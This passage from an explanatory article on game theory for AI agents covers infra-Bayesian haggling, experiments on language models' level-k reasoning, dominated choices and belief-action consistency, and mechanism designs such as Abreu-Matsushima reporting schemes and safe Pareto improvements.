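*Infra-Bayesian haggling* calls hypotheses like the fourth and fifth password hypotheses. Ann must first make a certain sequence of moves, during which Bob may do anything. After that, he cooperates as long as she does. If she defects, she has to enter the password again. Bob has the same six hypotheses about Ann, and play might go like this:

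| Round | Ann | Bob | Hypotheses that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | Defects | Both agents' hypotheses worth 5 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | None |
| 3 | Defects | Defects | Both agents' hypotheses worth 4 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | Bob's hypothesis that Ann cooperates whenever he does |
| 5 onwards | Cooperates | Cooperates | None |

In round 1, each agent tries to exploit the other and learns that the other doesn't always cooperate. Each then hopes to get an average payoff of 4 by alternating between cooperating and defecting. This fails in round 3, when both defect even though each expected the other to cooperate.

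Both now demand 3, but they draw different hypotheses. Ann draws the one whose password is two defections. She has just defected, so she defects once more. Bob's hypothesis is that she cooperates whenever he does, and her defection refutes it. He then draws the one whose password is two cooperations, and his cooperation in round 4 counts as the first. From round 5 on, neither sees anything that contradicts its hypothesis, so they cooperate forever.

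The agents could also fail to reach cooperation. If all of Ann's hypotheses worth 3 failed before the two settled into cooperation, she would be left with the hypothesis that Bob may do anything. She would then defect in every round, Bob's remaining hypotheses worth 3 would fail too, and both would get 1 from then on.

### What is proved

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* proves a guarantee for one agent. If a hypothesis on Ann's list is true, then as her discount factor approaches 1, her average payoff is at least the value of that hypothesis, whatever Bob does within its limits. Bob's moves never contradict the true hypothesis, so Ann never settles for one with a lower value. A false hypothesis with a higher value does little lasting harm, because Ann gets roughly that value until Bob's moves contradict the hypothesis, and then she drops it.

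The proof also shows that her average payoff can fall short by at most 3(1 − δ)hn²R, where h is the number of hypotheses, n is the largest number of situations in any of them, and R is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. In the example, h is 6, n is 3 and R is 5, so the limit is 810(1 − δ). This is about 0.08 if δ is 0.9999, but 8.1 if δ is 0.99, which guarantees nothing because it is larger than R. In a further result, the list of hypotheses grows as the agent becomes more patient, and eventually includes every hypothesis of this kind.

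The guarantee requires much less than a grain of truth about Bob's strategy. Ann needs some true hypothesis about what he will do, but it doesn't have to describe his program. If her only true hypothesis is that he may do anything, the guarantee may be weak. In matching pennies, her guaranteed payoff is then −1, while tossing a coin would secure an average of 0. The guarantee is lower because this version of the theory considers only deterministic plans and assumes that, in the worst case, Bob can respond to Ann's current move.

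The proof also assumes that mistakes are recoverable, meaning that Ann can get back to the starting situation from any situation in a hypothesis. This excludes grim trigger, the strategy of defecting forever once the other player defects. The restriction matters because a haggling agent is likely to begin by defecting, since the hypothesis that the other always cooperates is simple and promising. If Bob plays grim trigger, he would never cooperate with Ann after that first move. The same could happen with a business partner who ends the relationship after one betrayal.

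### What is only expected

The guarantee doesn't explain why Ann and Bob cooperated in the example. Ann's last hypothesis is true only if Bob would respond as it describes to anything she might do, including later defections. But he was using the same procedure as Ann and would have changed his plan if she had defected. Her hypothesis was therefore false, though it never failed on the moves they actually made.

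*Infra-Bayesian haggling* offers informal arguments about what happens when such agents meet. The first concerns games with a single Pareto-efficient outcome, one that can't be improved for one agent without making another worse off. In the channel game, for example, both agents do best if both choose High. The agents should find this outcome if their lists contain enough passwords of different lengths, because the number of passwords doubles with each added move, while the number of ways the agents can be out of step grows much more slowly. If hypotheses have up to 20 situations and an agent draws a password hypothesis a tenth of the time, there are roughly 40,000 relative timings for two agents but on the order of a million passwords, so they have many chances to finish together.

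The post predicts one of two results for two-player games in general. Either play ends close to a Pareto-efficient outcome, or one agent gets only what it could secure by itself while the other makes the best reply to it. The result depends on how quickly each agent lowers its demands. If Ann has slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses than Bob, they will probably cooperate in some rounds while he exploits her in others. If she has far fewer, she may lower her demand to 1 while he still demands more. He could then average as much as 4⅓ with the payoffs above, but the post treats mutual defection as more likely because the hypothesis that Bob may do anything is so simple.

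This gives developers a reason to build agents that concede slowly. If all developers did this, their agents could spend a long time in mutual defection before agreeing, which would be bad for the agents unless they are very patient.

With three or more agents, even the informal argument doesn't guarantee an efficient result. In one of the post's examples, adapted here to Ann, Bob and Carol, each asks for 1, 2 or 3. All three get what they ask for if Ann and Bob both ask for 3 and Carol asks for 1, or if Ann and Bob both ask for 1 and Carol asks for 3. If Ann and Bob both ask for 2, they get it and Carol gets nothing. With any other combination, everyone gets nothing. If all three start at 3 and lower their demands at the same pace, Ann and Bob stop at 2. All three would have been better off if Carol alone had lowered her demand to 1.

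Kosoy supervised the work and warns that her review of *Infra-Bayesian haggling* is "hardly impartial". But she calls the argument that agents would reach such outcomes "pretty informal" and says that nobody has yet rigorously stated the claim to be proved. She sees two ways to complete the argument. Researchers could make these outcomes a design goal and look for efficient algorithms that achieve them, or they could show that the outcomes follow from reasonable requirements on each agent alone. The second would be more useful to separate developers, since each could meet the requirements without knowing how the other agents work.

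## How do language models reason about other players?

The guarantees described so far hold for agents that follow a stated rule, such as choosing best replies or updating by Bayes' rule. Many agents now run on language models, which nobody has programmed to follow such a rule. Experiments can test how closely a model meets each assumption by checking whether it avoids dominated choices, how many rounds of elimination it can carry out, and whether its choices fit its stated beliefs.

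### Guessing games

In the standard guessing game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The target can't exceed 66.7, so any higher guess is weakly dominated. If nobody guesses above 66.7, the target can't exceed 44.4. Further rounds of elimination lower the limit to 29.6, then 19.8, and eventually to zero, the Nash equilibrium.

People rarely get that far. In 1995, the economist Rosemarie Nagel found an average guess of 36.7. Economists often describe such guesses with level-k reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and guesses 50 on average. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0 and guesses 33, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1 and guesses 22, and so on. A level-k choice survives at least k rounds of elimination, but the level-k model makes sharper predictions because it also specifies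 what a level-1 player believes about level 0.

In a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, a player who can work through every round of reasoning should still guess 20 if it expects the others to average 30, so a high guess doesn't prove shallow reasoning. To separate reasoning ability from beliefs about opponents, Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, told models that they were playing against humans, other AI models, or AI models like themselves. Each of 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played all three versions 50 times.

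Twelve models, including o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically guessed about 20 against humans and 0 against AI models. Nine others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, also guessed lower against AI models, but the difference was smaller. The remaining seven, mostly older or smaller, made no clear distinction or an irregular one. GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50 whoever the opponents were, and GPT-4.1 nano guessed 0. No model's typical guess was above 66.7, the cutoff for the first round of elimination. The guesses of 20 would be eliminated in the fourth round, but they seem to reflect what the models expected of people, since the same models guessed 0 against AI models.

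Kim interprets the differences as self-awareness. A simpler reading is that the description of the opponents changed what the models expected them to do. The typical guess was the same for "other AI models" and "AI models like you" in 13 of the 21 models that distinguished AI from humans. The wording may also have pushed guesses towards zero, because one part of the paper describes the AI opponents as "advanced", although the printed prompts don't contain that word.

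Zero was not necessarily a good guess either. If all 28 models had played one another in the second version, the average would have been roughly 9 and the target roughly 6, so a model that guessed 6 would have beaten those that guessed 0. The models that chose zero seem to have overestimated how much some of the other AI systems would reason.

The game is also famous, so a model may recall an answer instead of working one out. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that, among models with up to 14 billion parameters, larger ones tended to play at higher levels, but a model with 32 billion settled on a constant guess. The paper concludes that a model retrieves whatever level its training associates with that kind of game.

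### Counting steps in less familiar games

In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) tried to limit recall by using one new game and altered versions of three known ones. They designed each game so that different levels of reasoning lead to different choices. In the new game, five players sit in a ring and each asks for an amount from 1 to 20. Players receive what they ask for, plus 10 if they ask for exactly 3 less than the neighbour on their left, and plus 3 if they ask for exactly 7 more than the neighbour on their right. A level-0 player asks for 20, and the next three levels ask for 17, 14 and 11. A level-4 player asks for 18, so a model can't find the answer by subtracting 3 at every step.

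The other games were a two-player request game, an auction in which losers also pay their bids, and a game in which two players each claim part of 20. Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasons. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the share of answers scored as correct, over targets from one to ten steps:

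| Game | Told the depth: Sonnet 4.6 | Told the depth: other three models | Shown past moves: all four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request game | 49% | 88.5–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Auction | 54% | 87.5–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Claims on 20 | 49% | 83.5–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |

When told the opponent's depth, Qwen and DeepSeek could usually carry out up to ten successive best replies, while Gemma tended to fail at nine or ten. People in comparable ring games manage about four at most, according to Zhang and Sarkar. Beyond the fourth level, Sonnet 4.6 usually stopped one step short, though its individual best replies were correct. The shortfall begins at about the point where the prompts switch from describing the opponent's thinking in words to giving a level number, so Sonnet may have counted levels differently rather than reached a limit.

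The low scores in the last column are harder to interpret, because the past moves included random variation and the scoring did not account for it. In the request game, players ask for 50 to 70 and receive that amount, plus 24 if they ask for exactly 2 less than the opponent or 8 if exactly 1 less. Against an opponent at level 9, who should ask for 52, Zhang and Sarkar count only 50 as correct. The models chose 70 in 64 of 80 trials, which Zhang and Sarkar describe as falling back on the level-0 choice. But with the variation they specify, this opponent asks for 52 only about 76 percent of the time, so asking for 50 earns about 68.3 on average, less than the guaranteed 70 from asking for 70.

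The same problem affects the game in which two players each claim part of 20. If the claims add up to more than 20, the player with the smaller claim gets 80 percent of it and the other gets nothing. The test scores 18 as the correct answer, but against a level-1 opponent whose play varies, 18 earns about 5.9 on average, while 15 earns about 10.5. A model that chose the best reply to the evidence would therefore have failed the test.

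Telling a model how deeply its opponent reasons also removes the main difficulty for agents from separate developers, which is not knowing how far the other will reason. These results show that current models can follow a long chain of best replies, but they don't show how long a chain the models would expect an unfamiliar opponent to follow.

### Dominated choices in matrix games

A small payoff table with a strictly dominated action gives a purer test of rationality, because no belief about the opponent can justify that action. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games with two actions per player and randomly drawn payoffs, repeatedly against an opponent that used a fixed mixed strategy. In one prompt printed in the paper, action B pays 9.6 or 7.9, depending on the opponent's move, and action A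 pays only 4.2 or 4.4. The player chose A in two of the three past rounds shown. That history may be only an illustration, and a single case doesn't show how often models choose dominated actions.

Across the games, Llama achieved only 34 percent of the possible gain over choosing at random. All three models also favoured particular action labels, which partly explains their poor choices. A developer who tests a model with one set of labels may therefore see it choose dominated actions that it would avoid with another set.

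Testing models on random payoffs matters because they do worse without a familiar game to recall. According to Zhang and Sarkar, Nie and colleagues (2026) found that performance dropped dramatically when randomly generated payoff tables replaced named games. Georgousis and colleagues (2026) found that models kept playing a game's famous answer after the researchers changed the payoffs in a way that moved the equilibrium. Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is dominant, therefore doesn't show that a model can recognise dominance.

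A test for dominance also assumes that the model's goal is to maximize its own points in the table. A model trained to be helpful might cooperate in a one-round dilemma because it also gives weight to the other player's payoff. In that case the table leaves out part of the model's goal, and cooperating may be rational.

### Do choices fit the beliefs behind them?

Sobotka and colleagues compared each model's choices with two measures of its belief about the opponent. The first was the belief the model stated when asked. The second came from a probe, a simple statistical model trained to predict the opponent's strategy from the language model's internal activity. The probe was usually more accurate than the stated belief. In about 95 percent of games, a best reply to the belief decoded by the probe would have earned a higher payoff than the model's own play, and best replies to stated beliefs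 would also have earned more.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the internal activity to shift the decoded belief. The models' play moved in the expected direction in about 70 percent of matrix-game trials, compared with 50 percent by chance. The decoded belief therefore influences the choice, but only weakly.

Their prompt for the matrix games told the model to reply with only a single letter. When Zhang and Sarkar enabled reasoning and told models the opponent's depth, the models' choices closely matched the predictions in their written reasoning. Writing out the reasoning may help a model act on its beliefs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found some support for this when gpt-oss-20b navigated a grid with no other players. They estimated how much value the model lost by not choosing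 the best action given its decoded beliefs. Reasoning before each move reduced this loss from 0.47 to 0.27, even though the decoded beliefs became less precise.

A mismatch is harder to identify without a known payoff table. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a test that doesn't require knowing the model's payoffs. Suppose a model assigns many patients a 30 percent chance of having a disease but diagnoses it in only some of them. If the diagnosed patients turn out to have the disease more often than the rest, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities left out.

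Yamin and colleagues applied the test to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, on four medical tasks. They asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations so that one answer couldn't influence the other. All 16 combinations of model and task failed, though the stronger models failed by a small margin. Using the decision along with the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by about 5 or 6 percent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15 percent for Llama. In a second test, decisions generally shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose, with one clear exception.

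*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) extended this work to newer models and to Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy among them. The models read game transcripts and answered 16 questions about whether a given player was the werewolf, some requiring a probability and others a decision, such as how to vote or whether to accept a bet. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some answers predicted the others well. Across Werewolf and two other tasks, it explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in their answers. These models were also less affected by how a question was framed. Smaller models were much less consistent, so results from them may understate how well current leading models act on their beliefs.

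A mismatch between a model's stated beliefs and its actions can also come from the experiment. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tested models on five card, dice and board games with hidden information. Where their actions depended on the situation at all, a Qwen model chose best replies to its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance, while an OLMo model did slightly worse than chance. But the models were told to assume an unexploitable opponent when asked for their beliefs, and not when asked for an action. A model could rationally have used a different conjecture about its opponent in each case.

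### What a whole strategy reveals about beliefs

In a repeated game, a single move reveals little about a player's beliefs, because many strategies begin with the same move. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, therefore asked 394 students to choose a complete strategy before each of 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The ten options included always defecting, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each game continued after every round with probability 0.75. In the first and last games, the students also reported how likely they thought others were to choose each strategy.

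A player's choice of strategy for the whole game narrows down what she might believe about the other player. In one version of the game, mutual cooperation paid 32 per round, mutual defection 25, lone defection 50 and lone cooperation 12. Games lasted four rounds on average. Suppose Ann thinks Bob will play either grim trigger or permanent defection. Grim trigger earns her an expected 128 against itself and 87 against permanent defection, while permanent defection earns 125 and 100. She should therefore always defect unless she thinks the probability that Bob will play grim trigger is above 81 percent. In another version, mutual cooperation paid 48, which lowers the threshold to 16 percent. If Ann always defects in that version, she must think Bob is unlikely to play grim trigger, whereas in the first version she could defect even if she thought he probably would.

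Even a whole strategy doesn't reveal the level of reasoning. With the lower reward, permanent defection is the best reply both to someone who picks among the ten strategies at random and to someone who always defects. The first belief would make Ann a level-1 player and the second a level-2 player. A student might also choose it with beliefs that fit neither level. Gill and Rosokha therefore classified students by their choices and stated beliefs together, allowing for some error in both:

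| Consistent with | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both levels | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither level | 30.7% | 34.1% |

People don't match their choices to their beliefs perfectly either. In the first game, about a quarter of the students chose an exact best reply to their stated beliefs, and about half chose a strategy worth at least 95 percent of the best reply. Researchers should judge language models against figures like these as well as against perfect rationality. The method would suit language models because a researcher can ask for the strategy and the beliefs in separate conversations.

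*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) compared a model's written guesses about its opponent with its moves in repeated games. Against an opponent that moved at random, the model identified the strategy only 26 percent of the time but made the best move 87 percent of the time, because constant defection is the best response to random play and the model already preferred to defect when unsure. Against tit-for-tat, it misidentified the opponent in almost half of the rounds. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly took the opponent for one that always defects. Its own defections had produced much of that evidence, so a mistaken belief could sustain itself, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

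More experience may not correct such mistakes. Sobotka and colleagues measured how closely changes in the models' decoded beliefs followed Bayes' rule. The correlation fell to less than half its initial value by the tenth round of the matrix games. Theories in which agents learn to predict one another assume that they keep updating by Bayes' rule indefinitely.

### Centipede games and known last rounds

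Guessing games give only indirect evidence about centipede games and dilemmas with a known last round, though the reasoning in those games has a similar form, with one step for each round. The models that completed ten steps in Zhang and Sarkar's study could probably follow the argument through a ten-round dilemma, but whether they would act on it depends on what they expect of the other player. If the models that guessed zero against AI in Kim's study carried the same expectation into a dilemma, they would defect from the first round against other AI systems but might cooperate for a while with people. Two AI agents would then lose the gains from cooperation, whereas the same expectation harms nobody in a guessing game.

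That remains a conjecture, because players in a one-round guessing game never have to interpret a surprise. Initial and backward rationalizability differ in what an agent may believe after unexpected cooperation. Kang's repeated games don't settle it either, because they ended at random. García-Pola and colleagues (2020) estimated people's levels of reasoning in centipede games from their complete strategies but, as Gill and Rosokha note, did not ask about their beliefs.

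The missing test is easy to run on a language model. The researcher can write an unexpected cooperative move into the history of a three-round dilemma, then ask the model in separate conversations what it will do and what it expects in the last round. Changing the payoffs, action labels and story would help show whether the model is reasoning or recalling the textbook answer. Changing the description of the opponent would show how much the model's answer depends on who it thinks it is playing.

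### What people expect from language models

Agents will also meet people, who have their own beliefs about AI. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play the two-thirds game in groups of three for a prize of £3. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. The share of students who guessed zero was 4 percent against people and 15 percent against the models.

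Students always faced the models later in the session, so practice may explain part of the change. When the researchers left out the one session in which the game against people came first, the difference in average guesses shrank to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant. Guesses of zero were still three times as common against the models, but this evidence was also weaker because there were fewer students.

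Of the 11 students who guessed zero against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone would share the prize. Any common guess would split the prize equally, but at zero nobody can gain by deviating.

The students who chose zero expected the models to do the same, but both models guessed 50. ChatGPT justified its guess with a strategy it wrongly called the "centipede game". Any guess below 50 would have beaten the models, so these students won anyway. Their expectation would often have been correct for the newer models that Kim tested if those models knew they were facing AI, but not if they knew they were facing people.

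## Can rules be designed that work for every reasonable belief?

So far we have taken the rules of each game as fixed, but a platform, a regulator or the developers can often choose them. Bad rules can do harm, as in the quality-choice game, where rational agents drive a service to its lowest quality. Economists call a set of rules designed to reach some goal a mechanism. A mechanism implements the goal in rationalizable strategies if every combination of rationalizable strategies leads to the outcome the designer wants. The designer can then rely on common belief in rationality without knowing what else the agents believe about one another.

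### Small fines and a hundred reports

Designers often need a fact that only the agents know. Suppose Ann and Bob have both inspected a batch of sensors and know whether it is sound or flawed. A platform wants to accept the batch only if it is sound, but each agent earns a commission of 100 if the platform accepts it. If the platform asks each agent once and accepts when both say "sound", both may lie about a flawed batch. Even if the platform could detect lies afterwards, it would need a fine above 100 to deter an agent that expects the other to lie too.

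In 1992, the economists Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima showed that much smaller fines can be enough. The following rules apply their idea to the sensors:

1. Each agent chooses a gift, either a voucher worth 3 or one of the sensors, which is worth 6 if the batch is sound and nothing if it is flawed.
2. Without seeing the other's choices, each agent also reports 100 times whether the batch is sound or flawed.
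3. The platform picks one of the 100 positions at random and accepts the batch if both agents' reports in that position say "sound".
4. A report counts as false if it conflicts with the other agent's choice of gift. Each false report costs 0.01. The agent whose first false report comes earlier in the list pays a further 2, and both pay this if they tie.

Suppose the batch is flawed. Choosing a worthless sensor costs an agent 3 and can save it at most 2 in fines, so the first round of elimination removes every strategy that includes this choice. After that round, a report of "sound" counts as false.

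If a list starts with "sound", Ann does better by correcting that first report and leaving the rest unchanged. If Bob's first report is also "sound", the correction costs her a 1 in 100 chance of earning 100, which is worth 1, but saves her 2.01 because Bob alone now pays the larger fine. If Bob's first report is "flawed", the platform would have rejected the batch on that pair of reports anyway, so the correction costs her nothing and saves at least 0.01. The second round therefore removes every list that starts with "sound". The third round removes lists with "sound" in second place by the same argument, and so on. After 101 rounds, only honest strategies remain and nobody pays a fine.

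If both agents lied in every report, each would be 97 better off than if both were honest, but neither can justify being among the first to lie. With 1,000 reports, the larger fine could be as low as 0.2. Abreu and Matsushima proved that, with three or more agents, mechanisms of this kind can achieve almost any goal with probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, if the agents' preferences differ between the situations the designer wants to tell apart.

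Small fines require long chains of reasoning. Agents that stop after five rounds are certain to be honest only in their first four reports, and the platform has a 96 percent chance of picking a later one. With ten reports, eleven rounds are enough, but the larger fine must be about 10 and the gifts must be worth more. The language models that Zhang and Sarkar tested could often follow ten best replies, but here each agent would also have to expect the other to reason that far.

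### Which goals are within reach?

The gifts mean that this mechanism reaches the platform's goal only approximately. In 2011, the economists Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and Olivier Tercieux studied when a mechanism can implement a goal exactly in rationalizable strategies. They found a necessary condition called strict Maskin monotonicity. Suppose the designer wants one outcome in situation X and a different one in situation Y. There must be an agent and some alternative outcome such that:

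- in X, the agent strictly prefers the outcome intended for X to the alternative;
- in Y, the agent strictly prefers the alternative to the outcome intended for X.

This agent can act as a whistleblower. If everyone claims to be in X when the truth is Y, it gains by requesting the alternative, but it would lose by requesting it if the claim were true. Bergemann and colleagues also proved that the condition is sufficient for three or more agents, if the goal assigns a different outcome to every situation and a mild further condition holds.

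The sensor example meets the condition if the gifts count as part of the outcome. Suppose the platform intends to accept a sound batch and give Ann a sensor. If the batch is flawed but everyone calls it sound, Ann would rather have the voucher. If every agent wanted the same things whether the batch was sound or flawed, no choice of rewards could reveal its state, because the agents would face the same game in both situations.

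The condition rules out some simple goals. Suppose Ann sells Bob a data set that is worth either 10 or 14 to him. Both know its value, and the goal is for Bob to pay exactly that amount. If it is worth 14 and both say 10, neither can act as the whistleblower. Ann cares only about money, so her preferences are the same in both situations. Bob likes buying for 10 even more when the data set is worth 14. Any alternative he would turn down if the data set were worth 10 is still worse for him than buying for 10 when it is worth 14, because no alternative can give him more than the whole data set.

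### Three stages

A mechanism with several stages can reach this goal if the value is common knowledge. The economists John Moore and Rafael Repullo introduced such mechanisms in 1988. A version for the data set could work as follows:

1. Bob states the value. If he says 14, he buys at that price and the game ends.
2. If he says 10, Ann can sell at that price or challenge him. If she challenges, he pays a fine of 9 and may buy for 12.
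3. If he buys for 12, Ann also receives his fine. If he refuses, there is no sale and Ann pays a fine of 9 too.

Suppose the data set is worth 14 and Bob says 10. If Ann challenges him, he will buy it for 12, because it is worth more than that and he has to pay the fine of 9 either way. She gets 12 + 9 = 21 instead of 10, so she challenges, and he ends up with 14 − 12 − 9 = −7. Honesty would have given him 0. If the data set were worth 10, he would refuse to pay 12, so Ann would not challenge him.

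Economists hoped to use this method in contracts about facts that both parties can observe but a court cannot verify. According to *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Perfect and Almost Perfect Information*, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole used a three-stage mechanism to argue that such facts need not be an obstacle to contracting.

In 2012, however, Philippe Aghion and co-authors showed that slight doubts about the facts can break these mechanisms. Suppose both values are equally likely and each agent relies on an inspection. Bob's is wrong once in 1,000 times and Ann's once in 100. Assume Bob always reports what he found. If he says 10 and Ann found 14, she should trust his inspection over her own and put the chance that the value is 14 at only 9 percent. She should also expect him to refuse to pay 12, because even if he learned what she had found, he would value the data set at only about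 10.4. She therefore doesn't challenge him. But then Bob can save 4 by saying 10 when he found 14, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium. The argument works however rare the errors are, as long as Ann's are ten times as common as Bob's.

Aghion and co-authors also proved a general result about goals that fail a weaker form of the whistleblower condition, such as pricing the data set at its value. Any multi-stage mechanism that achieves such a goal when the facts are common knowledge also has an equilibrium with a bad outcome under some arbitrarily small doubts.

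Doubts about the other agent's rationality can also lead agents to lie. In the example, Ann should challenge a lie only if she thinks there is at least a 63 percent chance that Bob will then buy for 12. Bob expects to gain by lying if he thinks the chance of a challenge is below 36 percent. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2016) tested Moore and Repullo's mechanism on people in a laboratory in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*. Participants lied in a substantial number of cases, even when both sides knew the good's value exactly. Many of the lies came from people who doubted their trading partner's rationality.

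### Reporting before any surprise

Initial rationalizability, which allows an agent to believe anything after a surprise, permits the same failure. If Ann was certain that Bob would be honest and he lies, she may decide that he is irrational and would refuse to pay 12. Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, designed two-stage mechanisms that avoid this problem. When agents know the facts, these mechanisms can implement any goal under initial rationalizability. The agents first report at the same time, so neither has to interpret the other's report before making its own. For the data set, a mechanism along these lines could work as follows:

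1. Ann and Bob report the value simultaneously. If they agree, Bob buys at that price.
2. If they disagree, Bob pays a fine of 20 and may buy for 12. If he buys, the mechanism treats the value as 14, and otherwise as 10. Ann receives his fine if this matches her report. If it doesn't, she pays a fine of 20 too.

The first round of elimination settles Bob's choice in the second stage. He buys if the data set is worth 14 and refuses if it is worth 10, whatever he now thinks of Ann. The table gives Ann's payoffs if he chooses this way:

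| True value | Ann reports | Bob reports 14 | Bob reports 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 14 | 32 |
| 14 | 10 | −8 | 10 |
| 10 | 14 | 14 | −20 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Ann does better by being honest whatever Bob reports, so the second round removes her false reports. In the third round, Bob must expect her to be honest. A false report would give him −18 or less, while an honest one would give him 0, so he is honest too.

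The inspection errors that broke the three-stage mechanism do little harm here, because an agent that expects the other to report what it found still does best to do the same. Chen and colleagues prove that their mechanisms are robust to small amounts of incomplete information. But Aghion and co-authors' result covers any multi-stage mechanism, so this robustness cannot extend to every kind of small doubt. For example, an agent that is unsure of its own payoffs might draw extreme conclusions about them from an unexpected report.

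In experiments, Chen and colleagues found that one of their mechanisms worked well at getting people to report honestly, with or without complete information. It also led to efficient investment in a task where both sides had to invest before trading and each might fear that the other would capture the gains. It produced more honest reports and more efficient outcomes than several earlier mechanisms, and participants were willing to use it when they had a choice.

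### Beliefs without probabilities

An agent that meets unfamiliar software may have no basis for assigning probabilities to what the software will do. In *Possibilistic Beliefs and Higher-Level Rationality*, Chen, Micali and Pass (2014) describe agents that only distinguish the possible from the impossible. Each type of agent considers a certain set of types possible for the others. Its action is rational if no single alternative would be strictly better in every case it considers possible. These beliefs may be badly wrong. In an auction, for instance, one bidder may be sure that a rival values the item at more than 100, while the rival thinks this bidder is sure that the rival's value is below 10.

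Much as before, we eliminate actions in rounds. In each round, we remove an action for a type if another action is strictly better against every possible type of the other agents and every action that remains for those types. Chen, Micali and Pass prove that the actions left after k rounds are exactly those consistent with rationality and k − 1 layers of belief in rationality.

This standard removes fewer actions than ordinary rationalizability, because being worse than a mixture of other actions no longer rules an action out. In the game with Top, Middle and Bottom, Ann's Bottom is worse than tossing a coin between Top and Middle, but neither Top nor Middle alone is better than Bottom in every case. Bottom therefore survives, as does every other action in that game. To be safe with agents of this kind, a designer needs a mechanism in which each elimination relies on a single strategy that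 is better in every case.

The hundred-report mechanism has this property. The platform's random draw doesn't prevent this, because the rules specify its probabilities. The two-stage mechanism for the data set also has the property, and Ann doesn't need to know the exact value. If she considers 13, 14 and 15 possible, Bob would buy for 12 in every case, so she should still report 14. But if she also considers 11 possible, neither report is better in every case, and the guarantee no longer holds.

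### Improving on play that nobody can predict

All the mechanisms so far require someone who can collect fines and who wants a particular outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, instead take the perspective of the agents' owners. Each owner has delegated a game to a representative and trusts it to play well, but can't predict how the game will go. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that is certain to leave every owner at least as well off as under the original instructions.

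In their example, two countries claim a desert that contains oil. Each country's representative decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army:

| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
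| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Having an army is better whatever the other side does, so both representatives will raise one. Each may then demand the desert or refrain, and if both demand it, there is a war. Common belief in rationality doesn't determine whether they go to war.

Suppose both countries tell their representatives not to raise armies, and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were worth −3 to each side. The representatives then face a game with the same payoffs as the armed one. If they play it the same way, the countries get the same payoffs as before, except that war is replaced by a harmless dispute worth 1 to each instead of −3. Each country therefore gains 4p on average, where p was the probability of war, and neither needs to know p to know that it won't be worse off.

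The instruction about the −3 is essential. If the countries only banned armies, demanding the desert would always be better than refraining, so both would demand it and get 1. A country that had expected to get 2 because the other would back down would reject such a ban.

Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the representatives:

1. They never play strictly dominated actions, and removing these actions from the game does not change how they play.
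2. If two games have no strictly dominated actions and differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each player's payoffs, the representatives play them in corresponding ways.

The second assumption requires more than common belief in rationality, which would allow a representative to demand the desert in one game and refrain in the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the first assumption may fail if representatives can make binding commitments of their own or play repeatedly. The second may fail if the names of actions create focal points. This is a concern for language models, because those that Sobotka and colleagues tested favoured particular action labels.

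### Making the new instructions stick

A country that disarmed alone would lose 5, so each country's instructions must depend on the other's. For example, each could instruct its representative to play the new game if the other country's instructions are analogous, and to demand the desert with an army if they aren't. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that owners can adopt any safe Pareto improvement in a Nash equilibrium of this kind, as long as default play guarantees each owner at least its minmax payoff.

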